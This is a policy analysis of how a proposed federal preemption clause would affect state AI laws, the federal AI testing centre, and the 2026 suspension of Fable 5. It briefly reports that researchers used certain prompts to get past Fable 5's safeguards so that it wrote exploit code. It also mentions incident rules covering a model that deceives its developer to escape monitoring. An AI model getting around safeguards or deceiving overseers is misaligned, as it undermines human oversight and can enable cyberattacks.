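ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state legislators turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several wide-ranging ones, including efforts to hold developers accountable for biased systems. The newer laws deal with how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Only the rules on catastrophes are plainly about building models. Some statutes cover both building and use, and Bullock and Chilson classify several of them differently.

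The table shows how section 121 would likely affect each law. While the ban lasted, states could not enforce a law marked "barred" and could enforce only some provisions of a law marked "split".

| State or city law | What it requires | Whom it binds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Developers of frontier models | Mostly barred |
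| California AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | Companies that build generative AI for the public | Probably barred |
| California SB 942 | Marks in AI-generated images, audio and video | Makers of generative systems with over 1 million monthly users | Mostly saved |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Risk assessments, notices and opt-outs | Businesses that handle personal information | Split |
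| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duties concerning automated tools for important decisions about people | Companies that build or use the tools | Mostly saved |
| Texas's TRAIGA | No AI systems for certain harmful purposes | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Mostly saved |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Disclosures, crisis protocols and protections for minors | Chatbot operators | Saved |
| Illinois therapy law | No therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | Anyone offering therapy | Saved |
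| Illinois hiring law, New York City Local Law 144 | Notice of AI use, with a bias audit in New York City | Employers | Saved |
| California SB 1120 | A clinician's decision on medical necessity | Health insurers | Saved |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice | Anyone, including suppliers of copying tools | Saved |
| Layoff provision of Connecticut SB 5 | Notice of whether AI use is related to a mass layoff | Employers | Saved |

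### Two meanings of "developer"

State laws and section 121 often use the word "developer" for different companies. Under section 121, a developer decides what a model's training should achieve and carries out or directs the work on its weights. State laws typically use the word for a company that builds an AI system, whether or not it trains a model. Texas's definition covers anyone who develops an AI system offered in the state. Colorado's covers companies that build automated decision tools, or components intended for such tools, according to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*.

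The hiring-software company that rents a model and writes instructions for it is a developer under Colorado's law because it builds a decision tool, but not under section 121, because it never changes the weights. The company that trained the model is the developer under section 121. Colorado's definition would cover that company only if it intended the model to be a component of a decision tool, which may not be the case for a general-purpose model.

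A state law can regulate "developers" without being at risk of preemption, as Chilson argues. California's privacy rules, by contrast, could be at risk even though they put duties on "businesses", because some of those duties apply to training.

The definitions overlap when one company does both kinds of work. If the hiring-software company fine-tuned its model, it would be a developer under both Colorado law and section 121. Courts usually set aside only the provisions or applications of a state law that federal law displaces, as long as the rest can operate alone. Colorado could therefore lose its power to regulate the fine-tuning and still regulate everything else about the company's product.

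### The three frontier safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the template for much of the later legislation. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, securing their model weights and deciding when to use or release a model. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell state officials about serious safety incidents.

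The three laws differ in their deadlines, penalties and additional duties. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with members from industry, universities and civic groups, compares the laws with the June draft.

| | California SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
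| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own policies, according to ABC News. The June draft's licensed auditors would also judge whether those policies were adequate. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, while the Illinois law does not explicitly give any agency such power, Bullock notes.

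The list of affected laws from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office distinguishes "federalizing" these three from preempting others, but, as Roll Call pointed out, the draft makes no such distinction. Section 121 would displace a frontier safety law in the same way as any other law on model development.

Preemption might not displace every part of these laws, however. It would almost certainly displace the duties to publish safety plans and pre-release reports, at least where they concern how a developer tests a model and decides to release it, because the definition of development includes both activities.

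It is less certain whether states could still require incident reports. Suppose someone uses a model already on the market to attack a power grid. California could argue that it may still require the developer to report the attack, because section 121 preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. The developer would reply that several states and the federal government would then require reports on the same incident, which is the duplication the sponsors want to end. The section's wording favours California when the model is already on the market.

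Whistleblower protections have an even better chance of surviving preemption, because they regulate how a company treats its staff rather than how it trains or evaluates models. The same reasoning would protect the duty to tell a state agency who owns the company.

The whistleblower provisions matter because the June draft's protection is narrower. Bullock objects that it covers only people who report a violation of federal law, although legal work on a frontier model could also be dangerous. California's law protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks when they report that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law.

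The federal duties that replaced the rest would not match the state ones exactly. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had almost no revenue would have to publish a report on the model in California, but not under the June draft, which exempts companies with $50 million or less in revenue. A company now subject to the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would usually have 15 days under the draft.

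The definition of an incident would change too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover. The July bill includes them. The draft is stricter in another respect, because it would require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if the theft harmed nobody.

### California's laws on training data and watermarks

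AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of the data they trained it on. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The law has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan cites this breadth as a reason to preempt the law, because the sponsors wanted to limit transparency duties to frontier companies.

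Frontier developers might not have to describe their training data either. Rep. Obernolte's office lists the required contents of a federal model report, which include the model's release date, supported languages, intended use and risk assessments, but not training data. The June draft would create a template for documenting models that includes the training data's cutoff date, but this is a pilot programme and a much smaller disclosure than California's.

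Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, and even Chilson accepts that parts of the law arguably regulate model development. But California can argue that section 121 protects AB 2013, because it preserves state laws on "offering" a product that contains a model. AB 2013's duty arises when a company makes its product available to Californians, and the law defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for the public.

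A state would probably fail if it defended a required summary of training data as a condition of sale, like other attempts to recast a rule on training this way. The summary describes only what a company did before release, and a company that kept no records might have to change how it collects data to write one.

The watermarking law, SB 942, is a surprising entry on Trahan's list. It applies to companies whose generative systems have more than 1 million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, audio and video their systems produce, let users add a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. Trahan's office says the draft would preempt part of this law but does not say which.

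The visible label and the checking tool are features of a product, so the hidden mark is the requirement most likely to count as regulating model development. An engineer can train an image generator to put a mark in everything it makes, but a company can also use separate software to add the mark to each finished file without changing the model's weights. Since companies can comply this way, a court would have little reason to treat the law as a rule on model development.

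The office explains that the draft would have a federal standards agency develop voluntary standards instead of imposing a mandate. That is a policy reason for overriding California's law, but it doesn't make the wording of section 121 cover that law. If the sponsors want to preempt state watermarking rules, they should write a clause that names those rules.

### Texas's ban on harmful purposes

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, prohibits people from developing or deploying AI systems for purposes that include inciting self-harm, discriminating unlawfully, and producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It also prohibits anyone from intentionally developing or distributing a system that describes sexual conduct in text conversations while imitating a child. The act puts separate limits on state agencies, such as a ban on using AI to give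 people social scores.

Bullock says section 121 would almost certainly preempt Texas's TRAIGA, citing its bans on developing systems that imitate children or produce abuse material. Chilson replies that those bans concern AI systems, while section 121 covers only models. He also cites a provision that bars the attorney general from seeking civil penalties "for an artificial intelligence system that has not been deployed". In his view, this means Texas prohibits any enforcement against model development.

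Chilson is right about most of the act but overstates what that provision does. A person can rent a model and instruct it to act as a chatbot that imitates a child, without training anything. Section 121 would let Texas punish that person. The provision on undeployed systems only bars the state from seeking a penalty before deployment. It does not require the attorney general to ignore what the developer did beforehand.

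Suppose a man fine-tunes an image model to produce child sexual abuse material and then publishes the weights. Texas could seek one penalty for developing a system with that intent and another for distributing it. Section 121 would probably bar the first claim, because the only development he did was fine-tuning a model. The second claim should survive because it concerns an act upon deployment. A prosecution under criminal laws that apply with or without AI would also survive.

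The difficult case is a man who trains such a model and never shares it. Texas cannot seek a civil penalty under TRAIGA until the system is deployed, so section 121 would take little practical power from the state in this case either. Prosecutors could still charge him with possessing the illegal images he used for training.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's older act on algorithmic discrimination, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent biased results. The new law is less onerous. It regulates technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist consequential decisions about individuals, such as whether to hire someone.

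Bullock lists the law among those that section 121 would almost certainly preempt, but he does not say which of the law's duties he means. Chilson answers that preempting "the entirety" of the law is almost certainly wrong. Bullock did not say that section 121 would preempt the whole law, so the two may disagree less than they appear to. Chilson also concedes that some companies building components for decision tools may be model developers whom section 121 would protect.

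Because of the law's definition of a developer, the outcome would depend partly on which company Colorado was regulating. Suppose three companies sell tools for scoring loan applications:

- The first writes instructions for a rented model. It develops no model, so section 121 would not affect Colorado's power over it.
- The second buys a finished scoring model and builds a screen and a database around it. Colorado could regulate this company too.
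- The third trains its own scoring model on past loans. Colorado could not write rules specifically for that training, but it could regulate how the company sells the tool and how lenders use it.

Whether the third company's paperwork duties survived would depend partly on when they arose. If Colorado required it to describe the tool's known limits to each lender, that duty would probably survive because it would arise on sale. A duty to test the model for bias before the first sale would probably be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state AI laws mix such duties and sometimes require risk assessments before deployment for tools that employers will later use.

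The duties of lenders and employers are easier to classify because these companies use AI tools. A lender that trained its own scoring model would again be both a developer and a user, and section 121 would protect it only as a developer.

### California's privacy rules and section 7153

California's privacy agency has written rules for automated decision tools under the state's general privacy act. A business that uses these tools for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must tell people beforehand and in many cases let them opt out. Section 121 would not preempt these rules because they govern use.

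Other provisions concern training. A business must assess the privacy risks before it processes personal information to train a tool for significant decisions. Under Section 7153 of the rules, a business that trained a tool on personal information and supplies it to another business for such decisions must also give that customer the facts it needs for its own risk assessment.

Bullock says section 121 would almost certainly preempt some of the privacy rules. Chilson cites section 7153 as a rule that arguably regulates model development, but he may be conceding more than he needs to. The section's duty arises when one business makes a tool available to another, so California could defend it as a rule on distribution. The supplier also has to share only facts it already has, so it can comply without changing how it trains the model.

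The assessment before training is more vulnerable to preemption. If an employer wants to train a hiring model on ten years of staff records, California requires it to assess the risks first, so the rule directly regulates development. The state could reply that the privacy act is a general law and that it also requires the same assessment before other risky activities, such as selling personal information. But the provision on training singles out companies that train decision tools, and a court would probably judge it separately from the rest.

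Some of those tools may fall outside section 121. California's definition covers technology that uses computation to replace human decisions, whether or not it learns from data. A points system that an expert wrote by hand isn't an AI model under the June draft because its values don't come from machine learning, so section 121 would not protect a company that built one.

### Idaho and the chatbot laws

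Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to operators, meaning those who make a conversational AI service available to the public. They must make disclosures, maintain a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide tools for managing accounts and privacy. The act creates no liability for a model's developer when a third-party operator violates it.

Bullock is unsure whether section 121 would preempt laws of this kind, because training or fine-tuning might be the only realistic way for operators to comply. Chilson calls Idaho's law the opposite of a law on model development. The exemption for developers supports his view, but it protects them only from liability for what another company does. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot must still meet the operator's duties.

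The exemption doesn't fully answer Bullock's point, because he asks what operators would have to do in practice. But operators can meet most of these duties without retraining a model, so Idaho's law should survive even if a court looks at its practical effect.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, should also survive. It requires operators to maintain a crisis protocol and to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Operators must also remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Utah's simpler 2024 law requires certain businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI, and others to say so when asked, according to a 2025 summary from the Senate Commerce Committee.

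Some of the laws cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation require a chatbot to be incapable of causing a particular harm, and laws like these could be harder to classify. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things.

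Section 121 probably would not have preempted the bill, because the bill set a standard for the finished product and didn't prescribe any training or test. Under Bullock's reading, preemption would depend on whether companies could meet that standard without retraining a model.

### Laws on therapy, hiring and insurance

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. A company that offers an AI therapist can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law does not restrict how developers train the underlying model, so section 121 would not affect the law.

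Another Illinois law makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. Americans for Responsible Innovation classifies such protections as rules on development, but the law does not require anyone to repair a model. An employer can comply by changing its criteria or its tool.

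New York City's Local Law 144 closely resembles the redrafted version of the invented purchasing law. An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the previous year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary. An auditor can do this after the model's release, so the city doesn't require the developer to test anything in advance.

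The June draft's ban applies to states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities, but its exceptions mention only "State" laws. A developer might therefore argue that the exceptions do not protect city laws. New York City's bias audit rule would not need an exception, because auditing a tool in use doesn't specifically regulate model development. The bans on rent-setting algorithms in cities such as San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis would not need one either.

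California's SB 1120 bars health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. A licensed clinician has to make that decision. An insurer can comply by changing its procedures, whatever model it uses.

Colorado's rules for life insurers are harder to classify. They require insurers that use certain outside data about customers, such as shopping habits, to prevent unfair discrimination. An insurer's written procedures must cover how it designs, develops and tests its predictive models as well as how it uses them. If the insurer trained one of those models by machine learning, it would be a developer under section 121, and the development requirements could be preempted.

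Colorado would reply that its rules are laws of general applicability because they apply equally to algorithms that involve no AI. That argument is fairly strong, since the rules also cover ordinary statistical formulas. Counting AI laws by title could miss some effects of section 121, because an insurance rule like Colorado's may contain a few lines about developing models.

### Laws on copied voices, social media and layoffs

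Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Section 121 probably leaves this second provision in place, because it regulates distribution and covers every kind of tool. Texas's 2019 law on deceptive election videos probably also stays in force, since it punishes people who make a deepfake to influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote.

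Americans for Responsible Innovation also counts state laws on addictive social media among those at risk. One of New York's laws bars platforms from showing minors certain feeds ranked with their personal data unless a parent consents. The ranking software is often a model the platform trains itself, but the platform can obey the law by showing posts in chronological order, without retraining anything. A law that instead forbade platforms to train ranking models to maximise children's time online would probably be preempted.

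One provision of Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell the state's labour department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI, so it concerns neither a model nor a product. The June draft would require a similar federal notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, including an estimate of the share of lost jobs due to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Section 121 would let Connecticut keep its own rule alongside the federal one.

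### The same laws under the July bill

Most of the disputed laws would be more likely to survive under the FRONTIER Act, because section 9 preempts state law on only three subjects. California could probably keep AB 2013, because the training data summary it requires is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. Section 9 would also leave SB 942, TRAIGA and Idaho's chatbot law in place, along with nearly all the duties in Colorado's law and California's privacy rules.

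The frontier safety laws would fare worse in one respect, because the July bill explicitly covers incident reporting. California could no longer argue that it may require reports about models already on the market. But states could probably keep their whistleblower protections and ownership filings, which are outside the bill's three subjects.

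## What state and federal oversight of developers has done so far

Supporters of preemption say that differing state rules on development cost developers a great deal, and that the federal government can oversee developers better than states can. Events in 2026 allow a partial test of both claims. California's frontier safety law has been in force since January, and in June a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, for nearly three weeks.

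### What state rules on development cost

The number of AI bills introduced is a poor guide to developers' compliance costs. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in a June story that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. But bills that fail impose no compliance costs, and many that pass concern how AI is used. The best-known laws that mainly govern how companies build models are the three frontier safety laws and AB 2013, California's law on training data.

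Much of the evidence on cost comes from other fields, such as Londono's comparison with other digital technologies and the state privacy laws that other supporters cite. Figures from privacy law can't isolate the cost of rules on model development, because a privacy statute can bind any business that keeps customer records, while a frontier safety law binds a few developers. An estimate for all AI rules together would have a similar flaw, because much of the total would fall on banks, employers and hospitals, whose duties section 121 would leave in place. The relevant cost for section 121 is the extra amount a developer spends to comply with several states' rules on development rather than one state's.

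The extra cost of complying with frontier safety laws in several states is probably small. Bullock describes the laws' transparency requirements as substantially identical, so a developer can write one safety plan for all three states. Incident reports take a little more work because the deadlines differ, but a company that always meets the shortest deadline can send much the same report to all three. It must also file details of its ownership in New York and Illinois. These tasks take lawyers' time, but they don't require a different model for each state, and the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies.

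The independent audit in Illinois will cost more. Preemption wouldn't save the largest developers that expense, because the June draft would require them to hire a licensed auditor for a broader audit. Those companies could easily spend more under the federal rules than under all three state laws. The clearest savings would go to frontier developers with $50 million or less in revenue, which the draft exempts.

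Supporters can answer that the three laws will diverge. Illinois borrowed from California and New York and then added its audit, and New York's financial regulator can write rules that no other state has. Bullock also expects more demanding state laws over the next three years, though he welcomes them. The patchwork argument for section 121 therefore rests mainly on a forecast. The forecast is reasonable, but Congress could deal with duplicate paperwork more directly by making states accept a copy of the federal plan or report in place of their own.

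### What California's law has produced

SB 53's most visible result is a set of published safety plans of uneven quality. About five months after the law took effect, Bullock wrote that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had complied with a plan that described its precautions only in cursory, general terms. Musk often warns that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. Competitors' plans typically contained much more, but California had no realistic way to make xAI match them.

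The law also gives a developer some reason to promise little, because it requires the company to follow its own plan. Officials can check whether a company ran a test named in its plan and held back a release if the result required it, but they will struggle to show that a company broke a promise only to take risks seriously. The law accounts for little of the strength of the better plans, because those plans go further than it requires.

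Bullock's criticism is a good argument for a stronger law, but it need not be a federal one. If section 121 did not prevent it, California's legislature could give a state agency the same power over the quality of safety plans that the June draft would give the Commerce Department. Bullock doubts that a state agency would use the power as rigorously as the Commerce Department would.

Incident reporting is harder to judge from outside. California's statute exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Even then, a low number could mean either that few incidents occurred or that developers reported few of them. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is modest for companies of this size, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

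### The administration's threat to sue

Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. The Associated Press reported that by mid-June the White House had given no sign of having sued a state over an AI law or withheld funds. The Justice Department had, however, joined xAI's suit against Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, and the court in that case blocked the act's enforcement.

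That was a success for the administration but a poor guide to how a frontier safety law would fare, because Colorado's act dealt with biased decisions rather than catastrophic risks. Someone challenging SB 53 would have to show that the Constitution bars states from requiring safety plans and incident reports. They might argue that the law compels speech or burdens interstate trade, though the second argument has been harder to make since the pork case.

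The threat doesn't seem to have frightened legislators much. Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier safety bill almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and its sponsor dismissed the order, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent."

### A testing centre with $15 million

Bullock says the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states. That is plausible for the government as a whole, which has spent decades writing and enforcing technical rules, but less so for the office that would oversee AI developers. That office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

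The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has little power. A web page of the same name from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists its tasks. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. The list includes no power to demand a model for testing or delay a release. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is in tension with a role as a neutral tester.

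The centre is also short of money. The think tank IFP puts the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, from an appropriation of up to $10 million and part of a temporary loan. IFP's analysts estimated how many people the centre would need for each task the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. They assumed a technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads, compared their staffing estimates with similar bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and added the cost of computing and contracts. They estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million.

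At IFP's rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical staff, with nothing left for computing or contractors. IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget, and its $84 million estimate depends on how thoroughly it thinks the centre should do each job. But the estimate covers only the Action Plan's tasks. Under the June draft, the centre would also write binding rules and license auditors, so even $84 million might be too little.

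Congress has not settled on how much to fund the federal AI security center. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Obernolte that would authorise only $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it after the chairman promised to work on the number later. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

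The federal government had already shown it was unprepared in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

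### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

In June the Commerce Department showed that the government could still act forcefully against a developer. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defending software against attack. Three days later the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

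The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as minor. When the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, all of them could do it.

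Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The company also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

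Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that matter for national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

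The order produced a tighter safeguard in under three weeks. It is much harder to say whether the danger justified withdrawing the model, because most of the detailed public account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the flaw. Anthropic also reports that the federal centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own test results do little to justify the order.

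Anthropic concluded that Congress should let the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise. He objects that the danger apparently caught officials by surprise, that they relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and that the company got no due process. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the outcome as a success, saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of partners, but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

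This record makes a strong case for a federal statute but a weaker one for section 121. California's law was in force throughout and did not stop the Commerce Department from acting, so the federal government evidently didn't need to preempt it first. The fix also fits poorly with the idea that national security is a matter of model development rather than use. Anthropic solved the problem by putting a filter around a model it had already released, and section 121 would leave states free to regulate safeguards on released products.

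### Who would run the federal rules

The federal centre has had trouble keeping a director. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in an August letter to the Commerce Department that Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers think the move could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. Critics fear that politics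 will shape its findings, or that the White House will mute them to please the industry.

Outsiders can see little of the voluntary arrangements either. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance. It also refused to give a non-profit key documents it had sued for on the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement to settle the lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. California's law at least requires developers to publish their safety plans, though xAI's contains little.

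Bullock warned in the summer that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety and might not make the new rules a priority. He thought a federal law would still be worth having because it would give a more willing administration the powers it needed. That is a good reason to create federal duties now, but it isn't a reason to end state duties before the federal ones work.

Congress could delay preemption until the centre had issued its rules and licensed enough auditors for the companies that need them. Large developers would then have to comply with both state and federal rules for a year or two, but the overlap should not cost them much because the state laws require much the same documents as the June draft. They would also have a reason to lobby for the centre's budget.
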